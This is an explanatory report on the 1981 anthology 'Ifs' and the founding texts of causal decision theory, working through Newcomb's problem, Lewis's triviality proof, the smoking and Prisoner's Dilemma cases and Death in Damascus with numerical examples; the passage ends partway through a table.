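# The 1981 anthology "Ifs" and the founding papers of causal decision theory

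## What is "Ifs", and what problem do its papers on decision address?

*Ifs: Conditionals, Belief, Decision, Chance, and Time* is an anthology of sixteen papers on conditionals, sentences of the form "if A, then B". The philosophers William Harper, Robert Stalnaker and Glenn Pearce (1981) edited it for the Dutch publisher Reidel. Most of the papers belong to logic and the philosophy of language, but two belong to decision theory, the study of rational choice: a two-page letter from Stalnaker to the philosopher David Lewis, and "Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility" by Allan Gibbard and Harper. Causal decision theory (CDT) begins with these two texts. It holds that an agent should judge an act by what it would cause, not by what it indicates.

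A person weighing an act wants to know how probable each outcome is if they perform it. The papers on decision all address the meaning of that "if", which has at least two readings. In some cases, what the person should do depends on which reading they use.

### The book and its parts

The volume is number 15 in the University of Western Ontario Series in Philosophy of Science. Reidel released the hardcover on 31 December 1980 with a 1981 copyright date, so some citations give 1980 and others 1981.

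Part 1 is Harper's survey of recent work on conditionals. Part 2 covers what Harper and colleagues call the classic Stalnaker-Lewis theory. It contains Stalnaker's "A Theory of Conditionals" (1968), Lewis's "Counterfactuals and Comparative Possibility", and Stalnaker's "A Defense of Conditional Excluded Middle", which was then new and concerned a logical principle on which he and Lewis disagreed. Part 3 consists of Stalnaker's "Probability and Conditionals" (1970) and Lewis's "Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities" (1976). Part 4 consists of the letter and Gibbard and Harper's paper.

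Part 5 covers the difference between indicative conditionals ("if she left, she took the train") and subjunctive ones ("if she had left, she would have taken the train"). It contains Stalnaker's "Indicative Conditionals", Gibbard's "Two Recent Theories of Conditionals", a paper by John Pollock on indicative conditionals and conditional probability, and Gibbard's reply to Pollock. The four papers in Part 6 concern chance and time. They are Brian Skyrms's "The Prior Propensity Account of Subjunctive Conditionals", Lewis's "A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance", Richmond Thomason and Anil Gupta's "A Theory of Conditionals in the Context of Branching Time", and Bas van Fraassen's "A Temporal Framework for Conditionals and Chance".

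For a reader interested in decisions, the most informative part of the table of contents is the subtitles of Parts 3 and 4, "The Ramsey Test Paradigm" and "Another Paradigm". The Ramsey test comes from a suggestion by the Cambridge philosopher F. P. Ramsey about how to decide whether you believe "if A, then B". You add A hypothetically to your beliefs, make whatever adjustments consistency requires, and see whether you now believe B. This tests what you would think on learning A. A pair of sentences from the logician Ernest Adams shows what the test leaves out. Almost everyone accepts "if Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did", because anyone who learned that Oswald was innocent would look for another assassin. Far fewer accept "if Oswald had not killed Kennedy, someone else would have". The second sentence is about what would have happened, and Part 4 uses such conditionals for deliberation.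 This report writes "if A were the case, S would be the case" as A > S.

The papers in Part 4 are older than the book. Stalnaker's *Letter to David Lewis* is dated May 21, 1972 (one bibliography wrongly has 1971), but it first appeared in print in *Ifs*. Gibbard and Harper presented a much shorter version of their paper in August 1975, at the Fifth International Congress of Logic, Methodology and Philosophy of Science in London, Ontario. A fuller draft, *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, circulated as a Northwestern University discussion paper from January 1976. The published version, which *Ifs* reprints, came out in 1978 in the first volume of *Foundations and Applications of Decision Theory*. Most readers therefore met Stalnaker's idea in Gibbard and Harper's version, some years before they could read the letter.

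### Expected utility, dominance and Newcomb's problem

An act's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. These probabilities must be chosen carefully, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he should not study. One act dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world, and the student is applying the principle of dominance, which is to choose the dominating act. His reasoning fails because studying affects which state comes about.

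Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) handles such cases by weighting each outcome by its probability conditional on the act. The conditional probability of S given A, or P(S given A), is P(A and S) divided by P(A). Suppose that passing is worth 10 to the student, that studying subtracts 1, and that his probability of passing is 0.9 given that he studies and 0.3 given that he does not. Under Jeffrey's rule, the value of studying is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and the value of not studying is 0.3 × 10 = 3. If the student used the same probability of passing for both acts, studying would come out worse by 1, whatever that probability was. In *Decision Theory*, Titelbaum counts it as an improvement on Leonard Savage's earlier theory that Jeffrey's applies even when the probabilities of the states depend on the act.

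But a conditional probability reflects correlations of every kind. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more probable on the next toss, although the first toss has no influence on the second. In the student's case, the act and outcome are correlated because the act helps cause the outcome, so following Jeffrey's rule is sensible. It may not be sensible when the correlation has another source.

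Newcomb's problem is the standard case of that kind. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

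| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column the lower figure is $1,000 larger, so two-boxing dominates. Choosing it on that basis doesn't repeat the student's mistake, because the prediction has already been made and nothing the agent does now can change it. Yet Jeffrey's rule favours one-boxing. The predictor very probably foresaw the agent's choice, so the million is very probably in the opaque box given that the agent takes only that box, and very probably not there given that the agent takes both. Under Jeffrey's rule, the much better chance of getting the million outweighs the extra $1,000 from taking both boxes.

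Lewis points out in *Philosophical Papers Volume II* that the predictor need not be nearly infallible, since even a slight correlation produces the conflict if the sure gain is small enough compared with the outcome correlated with the choice. The conflict can also arise without a predictor. A medical condition might cause both a pleasant habit and a disease, so that the habit is a sign of the disease without contributing to it. An agent who follows Jeffrey's rule may then give up the habit to avoid the bad sign, a policy Lewis sums up as "You make the news, so make the news you like best."

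In the letter, Stalnaker takes two-boxing to be the only rational choice in Newcomb's problem, assuming that there is no backwards causation. He blames the conditional probabilities in the expected utility formula and proposes replacing them with probabilities of conditionals, rather than giving up dominance or expected utility as a general guide.

### Truth in the nearest world

That proposal makes sense only if a conditional can be true or false, and so have a probability of being true. Stalnaker had supplied the truth condition in 1968. He starts with a true-or-false opinion survey containing the statement that the United States will use nuclear weapons if China enters the Vietnam war. The simplest logical analysis makes a conditional true whenever its "if" part is false. Someone convinced that China will stay out would then have to tick "true" for that reason alone, which is clearly a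 bad inference. A second analysis requires some logical or causal connection between the two clauses. But someone who thinks the United States will use nuclear weapons whatever China does will tick "true" while denying any such connection.

The Ramsey test gives the right result in both cases, but it is a procedure for deciding what to believe. Stalnaker wanted to know what makes the conditional true, regardless of what anyone believes. So he replaced the hypothetical stock of beliefs with a possible world, a complete way things might be. A > S is true if S is true in the nearest world where A is true, meaning the one that otherwise differs least from the actual world.

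In the formal version, a selection function f takes a proposition A and a world w and returns a single world f(A, w). A > S is true at w just in case S is true at f(A, w). Stalnaker imposes four conditions:

- A is true in f(A, w).
- The function returns the "absurd world", in which every contradiction is true, only if A is impossible.
- If A is already true at w, then f(A, w) is w itself, since no world is more like w than w.
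- If B is true in the world selected for B′, and B′ is true in the world selected for B, then the two selected worlds are the same. This keeps the ordering of worlds by nearness consistent.

These conditions fit some odd features of ordinary conditionals. For example, "if this match were struck, it would light" can be true while "if this match had been soaked overnight and were struck, it would light" is false, because the match is not soaked in the nearest world where it is struck.

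The function also returns exactly one world, and in that world either S or its negation is true. So for any possible A, either A > S or A > not-S is true. This is the principle of Conditional Excluded Middle, which Stalnaker defends in Part 2. Lewis rejects it because two worlds can tie for nearest. If a coin stayed in someone's pocket, for example, it may not be true that it would have landed heads if tossed, or that it would have landed tails. The dispute matters in practice because if neither conditional is true, their probabilities need not add up to one, and then they cannot serve as the weights in an average.

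The conditions do not settle which respects of similarity make a world near. Stalnaker treats this as a question about applying the theory, to be answered by context. The answer matters in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent takes only the opaque box. In the nearest world where the agent takes both boxes, either the opaque box has the same contents or the predictor made a different forecast to match the choice. The causal theory requires the same contents, because the choice does not cause the forecast and so does not change it. On that reading, the probability that the million would be there if the agent took one box and the probability that it would be there if the agent took both are each equal to the unconditional probability that it is there.

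### Why there can be two kinds of expected utility

All this would come to nothing if P(A > S) and P(S given A) were always the same number. Stalnaker himself had proposed just that. According to Stalnaker's 1970 paper, the probability of "if Nixon is nominated, then Johnson will win" should be the probability that Johnson will win on the condition that Nixon is nominated. In general:

P(A > C) = P(C given A)

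This is a numerical version of the Ramsey test. The ordinary definition of conditional probability fails when P(A) is zero, as it is for someone who knows that A is false. Stalnaker extended the probability calculus to cover such cases because he wanted to allow for beliefs such as that Kennedy would probably have won the 1964 election if he had lived. Jeffrey and the philosopher Brian Ellis had also put forward versions of the equation. It has strong intuitive support. Most people will say there is a one in three chance that a fair die shows a six if it shows an even number, and this is the conditional probability.

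Lewis proved in 1976 that the equation cannot hold in general. The version of the proof that Boylan and Mandelkern, in *Probability and triviality*, set out makes the assumptions explicit. Let P be an agent's probabilities, with P(A and C) and P(A and not-C) both above zero. The agent learns by conditionalizing, which means that after learning C the new probability of any proposition X is the old P(X given C). And the equation holds for P, for the agent's probabilities after learning C, and for the agent's probabilities after learning not-C, with A > C meaning the same thing throughout. Then:

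1. P(A > C) = P(A > C given C) × P(C) + P(A > C given not-C) × P(not-C). This is the law of total probability, which is true of any proposition.
2. P(A > C given C) = P(C given A and C) = 1. The left side is the probability of the conditional after learning C, and by the equation it equals the probability that C then has given A. But C is by then certain.
3. P(A > C given not-C) = P(C given A and not-C) = 0, by the same reasoning after learning not-C.
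4. Putting 2 and 3 into 1: P(A > C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not-C) = P(C).
5. By the equation for P itself, P(A > C) = P(C given A). Therefore P(C given A) = P(C).

So A would have no bearing on the probability of C, for any A and C that meet the conditions. For the fair die, let A be "the die shows an even number" and C be "the die shows a six". P(C given A) is 1/3 and P(C) is 1/6, but the proof would make them equal.

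We can use nearest worlds to see which step fails. Suppose there are six equally probable worlds, one for each face, and that the nearest even world to 1 is 2, the nearest to 3 is 4, and the nearest to 5 is 6. "If it were even, it would be a six" is then true in worlds 5 and 6, so its probability is 1/3, as the equation requires. Now the agent learns that the die does not show a six. The conditional is still true in world 5, one of the five remaining worlds, so its probability is 1/5, but the probability of a six given an even number is now 0. Step 3 fails because the conditional can be true when the roll is odd. The equation can therefore hold for an agent's beliefs and then fail when the agent learns something new.

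Defenders of the equation could deny that rational agents may always learn by conditionalizing, but Boylan and Mandelkern call this radical, since conditionalizing is central to orthodox Bayesian theory. Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, also showed that similar trouble arises even if the agent conditionalizes only on the members of some finite set of mutually exclusive pieces of evidence, or if evidence shifts the agent's probabilities without ever making anything certain.

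A more promising response is to let the meaning of "if" vary with the speaker's evidence, so that the conditional in step 3 is no longer the one in step 1. Lewis conceded that his proofs do not rule this out, and cited Stalnaker's paper in Part 5 as an example. Andrew Bacon's *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context* (2014) states a precise version of the equation that works this way and shows that it is consistent. This may well be the right account of indicative conditionals, but it helps less in Newcomb's problem. What would happen if someone took both boxes depends on what is in them, which does not change with what that person knows.

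The two probabilities can therefore differ, though Lewis's proof gives no reason to prefer either in deliberation. They differ in Newcomb's problem, where the choice depends on which one the agent uses. Gibbard and Harper therefore distinguish two averages: V, which uses conditional probabilities and measures how good the news of an act would be, and U, which uses probabilities of subjunctive conditionals and measures how well the act serves the agent's goals.

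## How do Stalnaker's letter and Gibbard and Harper's paper calculate expected utility?

Stalnaker's letter opens with a remark about probability. Take an agent's probabilities P and an act A, and assign each proposition S the number P(A > S). Those numbers form a probability distribution too, unless A is impossible, because the selection function returns exactly one world for A. If S1, ..., Sn are the possible outcomes of the act, and exactly one of them must happen, then exactly one is true in that world. So P(A > S1), ..., P(A > Sn) add up to 1 and can serve as weights in an average. Stalnaker proposes to use them for deliberation:

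u(A) = P(A > S1) × u(S1) + ... + P(A > Sn) × u(Sn)

Jeffrey's formula uses P(S given A) where this one uses P(A > S). Stalnaker argues for the change by saying that a person deliberating compares what will happen if they do one thing with what would happen if they did another. When P(S given A) is higher than P(S), the person takes A to be evidence for S, but they can do this without believing that A helps to bring S about. If they want S and A does nothing to bring it about, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for doing A, since the ostrich would be changing the evidence while knowing that the facts stay the same.

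A convinced one-boxer will reject that premise, and the letter contains no further argument for it. But the letter does show that someone who accepts the premise can keep the principle of expected utility and apply it everywhere, including in Newcomb's problem.

### Newcomb's problem with four worlds

The problem needs only four worlds, since the opaque box is full or empty and the agent takes one box or both. Assume the agent gives each choice a probability of 0.5, and the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes. Conditioning and imaging are two ways to suppose that the agent takes one box. Conditioning deletes the worlds where the agent takes both and scales up the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1. Imaging moves the probability of each two-boxing world to the nearest one-boxing world, which on the causal reading is the one where the opaque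 box has the same contents.

| World | Before the choice | Conditioned on one box | Conditioned on both | Imaged on one box | Imaged on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, takes one | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Full, takes both | 0.005 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Empty, takes one | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Empty, takes both | 0.495 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.5 |

Counting a dollar as one unit of value, the conditioned columns give V:

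- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The imaged columns give U:

- One box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000
- Both boxes: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

Two-boxing has a $1,000 advantage in U whatever probability the agent initially gives to taking both boxes, not only at 0.5. An agent who is 90% sure of taking both boxes thinks the opaque box is full with probability 0.108, so U is $108,000 for taking one box and $109,000 for taking both. V stays at $990,000 and $11,000, because once we condition on an act, it no longer matters how likely the agent thought that act was.

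Stalnaker adds that a two-boxer, having chosen, should bet that the million isn't there. The choice is new evidence, and the agent should condition on it, which lowers the probability of a full box to 0.01. Taking both boxes is still better by the agent's new beliefs, since it brings $11,000 on average and taking one would have brought $10,000. Stalnaker says that by choosing differently the agent "could have changed only the fair betting odds, not the facts".

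Gibbard and Harper prove a general result behind this remark, which Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, sets out. If A is true, the nearest A-world is the actual one, so A > S is true exactly when S is. Therefore:

P(A > S given A) = P(A and S) / P(A) = P(S given A)

Once the agent has learned that they did A, the two probabilities are the same, so the causal theory has to use the probabilities the agent holds before choosing. An agent who assessed each act with the beliefs they would have after doing it would be following evidential decision theory.

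### Mixed cases, and the man who may smoke

In Newcomb's problem the link between act and outcome is entirely non-causal, and in the student's exam it is causal. The letter's claim to have one principle for everything depends on the cases in between, where a correlation has both a causal and a non-causal part. The two parts can even cancel out. Suppose a drug halves the risk of death, from 20% to 10% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones, and nearly all the severe patients take it but hardly any of the mild ones do. About 10% of takers and 10% of non-takers then die. For a patient who doesn't know how ill he is, taking the drug is no evidence about survival, so V gives him no reason to take it. U does, because the drug would halve his risk of death.

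In Stalnaker's example, a man deciding whether to smoke does not know whether the correlation between smoking and cancer is causal. He thinks two explanations are equally likely. The genetic explanation is that a disposition to cancer goes with a nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke. The other is that smoking causes cancer in some cases. If the genetic explanation is true, he has no independent way of finding out whether he has the temperament.

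The letter has no figures, so these are illustrative. Half the population smokes. 30% of smokers and 10% of nonsmokers get cancer, so the overall rate is 20%. The man regards himself as a typical member of this population.

- Conditional probabilities: P(cancer given smoking) is 0.30 and P(cancer given not smoking) is 0.10, a gap of 20 points.
- If the genetic explanation is right, smoking would make no difference to his risk, which he should put at 0.20 either way.
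- If the causal explanation is right, his risk would be 0.30 if he smoked and 0.10 if he did not.
- Averaging over the two explanations, P(smoke > cancer) = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.25, and P(not smoke > cancer) = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15. The gap is 10 points.

The man should therefore count half of the statistical difference as a reason not to smoke. If smoking has a utility of 1 for him and cancer has a utility of −7, V is −1.1 for smoking and −0.7 for abstaining, while U is −0.75 for smoking and −1.05 for abstaining. With these probabilities, V is higher for abstaining and U is higher for smoking whenever cancer is between five and ten times as bad as smoking is pleasant. If cancer is more than ten times as bad, both are higher for abstaining.

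Stalnaker's stipulation about the temperament is important. Suppose the gene works by producing a craving that the man can notice. He has then already learned about the gene from the craving, and lighting a cigarette gives him no further evidence of it. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains that the non-causal part of the correlation then disappears from his conditional probabilities and no longer affects V. This is the "tickle defence" of evidential decision theory.

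### What Gibbard and Harper add

Gibbard and Harper start with a desirability function, D, which assigns a value to each fully specific outcome. V and U average these same desirabilities in different ways, so an evidential and a causal decision-maker can want exactly the same things and still choose differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gibbard and Harper argue that U is the genuine expected utility.

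Their second addition is a test for when dominance reasoning is sound. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, quotes their definition: a state S is causally independent of the choice between A and B if and only if

(A > S) if and only if (B > S)

If the agent is sure that each state S in a decision table would hold if the agent did A just in case it would hold if the agent did B, then P(A > S) = P(B > S) for each state. Both rows then get the same weights, so a row with the higher figure in every column must have the higher average.

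For Newcomb's problem, Dorst gives desirabilities of 0, 10, 100 and 101 to receiving $0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. If p is the probability that the opaque box is full, U is 100p for taking only that box and 101p + 10(1 − p) for taking both. Taking both has the higher U by 10 − 9p, which is always at least 1, so the agent can choose without knowing p. The student who reasoned that studying is pointless can't argue this way, because he might pass if he studied and fail if he did not.

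An evidential decision theorist can also endorse dominance reasoning, but only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, meaning that P(S given A) = P(S). In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are causally independent of the choice but probabilistically dependent on it. According to *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, each side accuses the other of something like the student's mistake.

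Gibbard and Harper also apply the theory to a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who think alike. In the textbook chapter's version, each prisoner gets 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets 8 years. If you are 80% confident that your partner will do whatever you do, and each year counts as −1, V is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4 for confessing and 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−8) = −2.4 for silence. Silence therefore has the higher V. But you cannot influence your partner, so U uses the same probability q that your partner confesses for both options. U is −5q for confessing and −1 − 7q for silence, so confessing is better by at least a year whatever q is. The case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with an ordinary person in place of the predictor.

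Gibbard and Harper's definition of causal independence is not quite right. Dorst imagines that today is his only chance to visit the zoo, and considers the proposition G, "One year ago, I was one year away from going to the zoo." G would be true if he went and false if he stayed at home. By the definition, G therefore depends causally on today's choice, although it concerns last year. Dorst concludes that conditionals cannot distinguish causal dependence from other kinds. I think a smaller repair would do, since G partly describes the act itself. Lewis's later version of the theory would exclude G because it requires states to concern matters distinct from the choice.

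### Is there always a fact about what would happen?

The smoking calculation relied on an assumption about chance. P(smoke > cancer) = 0.30 could mean that a fixed 30% of people would get cancer if they smoked, and the other 70% would not. It could also mean that every smoker runs a 30% risk and nothing settles in advance who will get cancer. The letter's formula requires the first reading, because it averages over conditionals that are each true or false.

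Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, has an example of what goes wrong otherwise. Someone offers you a bet on a coin toss. You pay $100 and get back $1 if the coin lands heads, so you lose either $99 or $100. Suppose that nothing settles how the coin would land. Then "if you took the bet, you would lose $99" is false, and so is "if you took the bet, you would lose $100". Both have probability zero, and

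U(take the bet) = 0 × (−99) + 0 × (−100) = 0

Refusing is also worth 0, so the formula permits you to throw away about $100.

Gibbard and Harper avoid this result by assuming Conditional Excluded Middle, which makes one of the two conditionals true. Fusco notes that they have reservations about this assumption. Lewis, who held that worlds can tie for nearest, called the objection from chance "decisive" in 1981.

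Stalnaker's defence is to treat such a tie as a kind of vagueness. For a coin that nobody tossed, several selection functions are equally acceptable. Some pick a heads world and some a tails world, and a sentence is true only if it is true on all of them. "Either it would have landed heads or it would have landed tails" is true because one half or the other is true on each selection, but neither half is true on all of them. This is a respectable defence of the logical principle, but Gallow points out that it does not save the formula for U, which needs one of the two conditionals to be true by itself.

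Lewis's 1981 repair takes the uncertainty about the coin out of the conditional and puts it into a chance. He has the agent consider dependency hypotheses, each of which fully specifies how the things the agent cares about depend causally on the available acts. With K standing for a dependency hypothesis, his formula is

U(A) = the sum, over every K, of P(K) × V(A and K)

V is Jeffrey's average, which treats the act as evidence. That causes no error here because K already states what the act can and cannot influence. The coin case needs only one K, which says that if you took the bet, there would be a 50% chance of losing $99 and a 50% chance of losing $100. V(A and K) is therefore −$99.50, so the bet is as bad as it looks. Newcomb's problem needs two, one saying that the opaque box is full whatever you do and the other that it is empty whatever you do. The formula again gives $500,000 for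 taking one box and $501,000 for taking both.

Brian Skyrms uses the same formula, but each of his K's fully specifies the factors outside the agent's influence, because he thought subjunctive conditionals were too ambiguous to base a theory on.

Lewis's repair assumes that there is always a fact about what the chances would be. Lewis had misgivings about this assumption but was content to "cross that bridge if we come to it". The philosopher James Joyce doubts that there is always such a fact. Suppose you had one more child than you will ever actually have. Joyce thinks there is no fact about what her chance of becoming a dentist would be. He and Howard Sobel therefore generalise imaging so that each world's probability can be spread over several A-worlds instead of all going to one.

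These differences rarely affect a decision. Gallow proves that, given modest assumptions about how to describe outcomes, the formulas of Stalnaker, Lewis and Joyce agree whenever there is a fact about which outcome each act would have.

### Causal or counterfactual?

None of these formulas contains the word "cause", and Brian Hedden (2023) has argued that the theory built on conditionals differs from causal decision theory proper, and is better. Suppose you want a window broken, and someone else's rock is already on its way to break it. If you throw your own rock, which takes some effort, it will knock the other one aside and break the window. Your throw would cause the result you want, but it is pointless because the window would break anyway. The slogan "choose the act that will cause good results" is therefore wrong, and Hedden prefers the name "counterfactual decision theory".

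Gallow replies that "cause" covers two relations. Your throw would be the cause of the breakage, which matters for deciding who should pay for the window. But whether you throw has no influence on whether the window breaks, and the founders of causal decision theory mostly wrote about influence. Every existing version of the theory tells you not to throw, as Hedden accepts.

Hedden also objects that no act causes itself, so a causal theory would ignore the value of an act done for its own sake, such as a walk before dinner. Gallow answers with Lewis's formula, which counts the value of the act itself because it assigns a value to each combination of an act and a dependency hypothesis. Suppose you care about the walk and about whether dinner ends with cake or jello, which the cook has already decided. A walk with cake is worth 4, a walk with jello 2, staying in with cake 2, and staying in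 with jello 0. If cake and jello are equally likely, U is 3 for the walk and 1 for staying in.

I think Gallow is right about the texts and Hedden is right about the slogan, which Lewis and Skyrms both nearly used in the opening lines of their papers. The older name also had a diplomatic purpose, because Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce wanted to include philosophers who agreed that agents should ignore what they cannot influence but who did not analyse influence in terms of conditionals.

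## Does the theory give the right advice in Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus?

Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. People who follow that advice usually leave with $1,000, while one-boxers usually leave with $1,000,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common objection to the theory is that it gets this case wrong, and the main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers do better.

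### Why two-boxers are poorer

One-boxers object by asking two-boxers, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Gibbard and Harper replied that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and "rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis quotes this reply in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*. On their view, two-boxers are poor because the predictor left them less to take. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty could not have won the million, since taking only that box would have brought nothing.

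Gibbard and Harper also changed the case so that both boxes are transparent. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* retells their version in a dialogue between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe, who both see that the left box is empty. Another player, Fred, sees a million in his. He takes only the left box, as the predictor foresaw, and gains nothing by leaving the other $1,000 behind. Erica agrees that this was a mistake, because Fred could see the million and his choice told him nothing new about it. V and U are both higher for taking both boxes here. Yet Fred goes home richer than Erica, so even a one-boxer has to admit that someone can choose foolishly and still end up rich.

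Erica answers that the comparison is fair only between people with the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. She and Fred had different evidence, since he saw a full box and she saw an empty one. In the original game she and Chloe had the same evidence, and with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, she would average $900,000 over many rounds and Chloe would average $101,000. Erica's answer does protect one-boxing from the transparent case, but Chloe can still ask why a fair comparison should require the players to have the same evidence but not the same amount of money in front of them.

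Lewis, himself a two-boxer, asked whether one-boxers must accept Gibbard and Harper's moral, and concluded that they need not. Suppose the predictor changes his rule and announces that he will leave a million whenever he predicts the act with the lower V. Let x be the probability that the million is there given that the agent takes one box, and y the probability given that the agent takes both. Then V is $1,000,000x for one box and $1,000,000y + $1,000 for both, so one-boxing has the lower V when x is less than y + 0.001.

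- If x is less than y + 0.001, the predictor rewards one-boxing. But then x is close to 1 and y is close to 0, so x is the larger by far.
- If x is greater than y + 0.001, he rewards two-boxing. But then x is close to 0 and y is close to 1.
- If the two are equal, neither act has the lower V and he never leaves a million. But then x and y are both about 0, and two-boxing is ahead by $1,000.

An announced policy of rewarding acts with low V contradicts itself, so no predictor can carry it out. V measures how good the news of an act would be, and a convincing promise of a million for an act raises its V. The predictor could reward low V only by surprise, and two-boxers can't say they were surprised, because they knew the rules of Newcomb's problem before they chose. Lewis calls the result a standoff, since two-boxers can consistently say that their poverty proves nothing and one-boxers can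 consistently say that it proves a great deal.

Some of Lewis's colleagues suggested avoiding the conclusion by supposing that the agent is already certain of taking both boxes, which leaves x undefined. Lewis replied that someone who is certain what they will do has stopped deliberating. His proof also doesn't cover the case with transparent boxes. In that case the player already knows whether the million is present, so the announcement no longer raises V for either act, and the predictor can enrich people who choose the act with the lower V. One-boxers who follow V need Erica's restriction to deal with that case.

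Bacon has since offered a more direct argument for two-boxing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he showed that only causal decision theory maximises the expectation of an act's actual value, which is roughly the value of what the act would in fact lead to. In Newcomb's problem, an act's actual value is what it would pay given what is already in the opaque box, and averaging this over whether the box is full or empty gives U. The argument explains what U is an average of, but it won't persuade many one-boxers, because "what the act would in fact lead to" already assumes that the contents of the box would stay the same.

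Gallow's Chloe links money to rationality differently. She says that a good choice creates wealth, and that one-boxers merely inherit theirs. Suppose the predictor pays any million it awards into the players' bank accounts the day before they choose whether to take $1,000. Erica would still leave the $1,000, so her choice would add nothing to her fortune, while Chloe's would add $1,000 to hers. One-boxing always brings $1,000 less than two-boxing would have. Erica is unmoved, because leaving the $1,000 is evidence that the million is there, and she thinks that is enough to credit her choice with the million.

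Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes Erica's side. In a passage quoted in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, he defines rationality partly as never ending up "envying someone else's mere choices". A two-boxer can reply that she envies the one-boxer's full box, and that taking only her own empty box would have left her with nothing. Causal decision theorists can concede that if you know in advance that you will face the predictor, it may be rational to make yourself the kind of person who takes one box, because that disposition will affect the prediction. But they maintain that taking one box is still a mistake when the time comes.

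### Would the box have been full?

Someone in Newcomb's problem takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. A friend says, "If you had taken one box, it would have been full," reasoning that the predictor would have foreseen that choice. Another says, "If you had taken one box, it would still have been empty," reasoning that the predictor had already acted. The first friend is using a backtracking conditional, in which a different present act implies a different past.

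English allows both readings of a counterfactual. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, borrows an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson about a man who stands at the edge of a roof and then steps down without jumping. It seems right to say that he would have died if he had jumped, but also that he would have lived, because he isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net.

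Critics began to dispute Gibbard and Harper's reading in 1978, the year their paper came out. Terry Horgan argued in 1981 that nearness between worlds is vague, and that in Newcomb's problem the agent should care more about keeping the predictor accurate than about keeping the box's contents the same. P(A > S) then equals P(S given A), so U equals V and recommends one-boxing. The formula for U therefore produces two-boxing only with the second friend's reading.

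*Two-boxing is irrational* adds that the backtracking reading is the natural one before the choice. An undecided player who knows the predictor's record would happily say "if I were to take one box, I would get a million", and would find it bizarre to say "if I were to take one box, I would get nothing". Gibbard and Harper have to count one of the conditionals that fit the predictor's record as false, even when the predictor never makes mistakes. But the article grants that they may stipulate which reading defines U. They have a good reason to exclude the backtracking reading, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person on the edge of a cliff should not suppose that she would have a parachute if she jumped.

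Stipulating what U means doesn't show why anyone should maximise it. The article argues that nobody should, using the example of a businessman who wants to make more than his rival would have made in his place. If he thinks the rival would have made a million, he has the ordinary goal of making more than a million. The two-boxer likewise wants to get more than she would have got by taking one box. Once she has decided to take both boxes, she expects the opaque one to be empty, so the corresponding ordinary goal is to get more than nothing. But she also thinks she will almost certainly get a million if she takes one box, so that goal doesn't favour two-boxing. The article concludes that she can justify her choice only by a goal described with a subjunctive conditional.

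The two-boxer does seem to have a reason she can state without a subjunctive conditional, which is to get the visible $1,000 as well as whatever is in the other box. But to explain why this should matter more to her than the million, she would need a subjunctive again, because she would say that the million would be there or not there whichever she chose. The original disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers was very close to the question of whether such a conditional can be a basic reason for acting.

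### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper found a harder case for their own theory. A man in Damascus knows that Death is due to meet him at midnight. He can stay or go to Aleppo, and he will survive if Death looks for him in the wrong city. Death is a good predictor of where he will be. Whichever city the man chooses, his decision is evidence that Death will be there and that he would be safer in the other. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, someone who has decided to take both boxes can still see that taking both is better.

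*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) gives a variant with numbers. The agent values her life at $1,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. Let p be her probability that she will stay in Damascus. Because Death predicts perfectly, p is also her probability that Death will be there. Her choice doesn't affect where Death goes, so U is 1,000(1 − p) for staying and 1,000p − 1 for fleeing.

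| Probability that she stays | U of staying | U of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 899 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 599 |
| 0.5005 | 499.5 | 499.5 |
| 0.4 | 600 | 399 |

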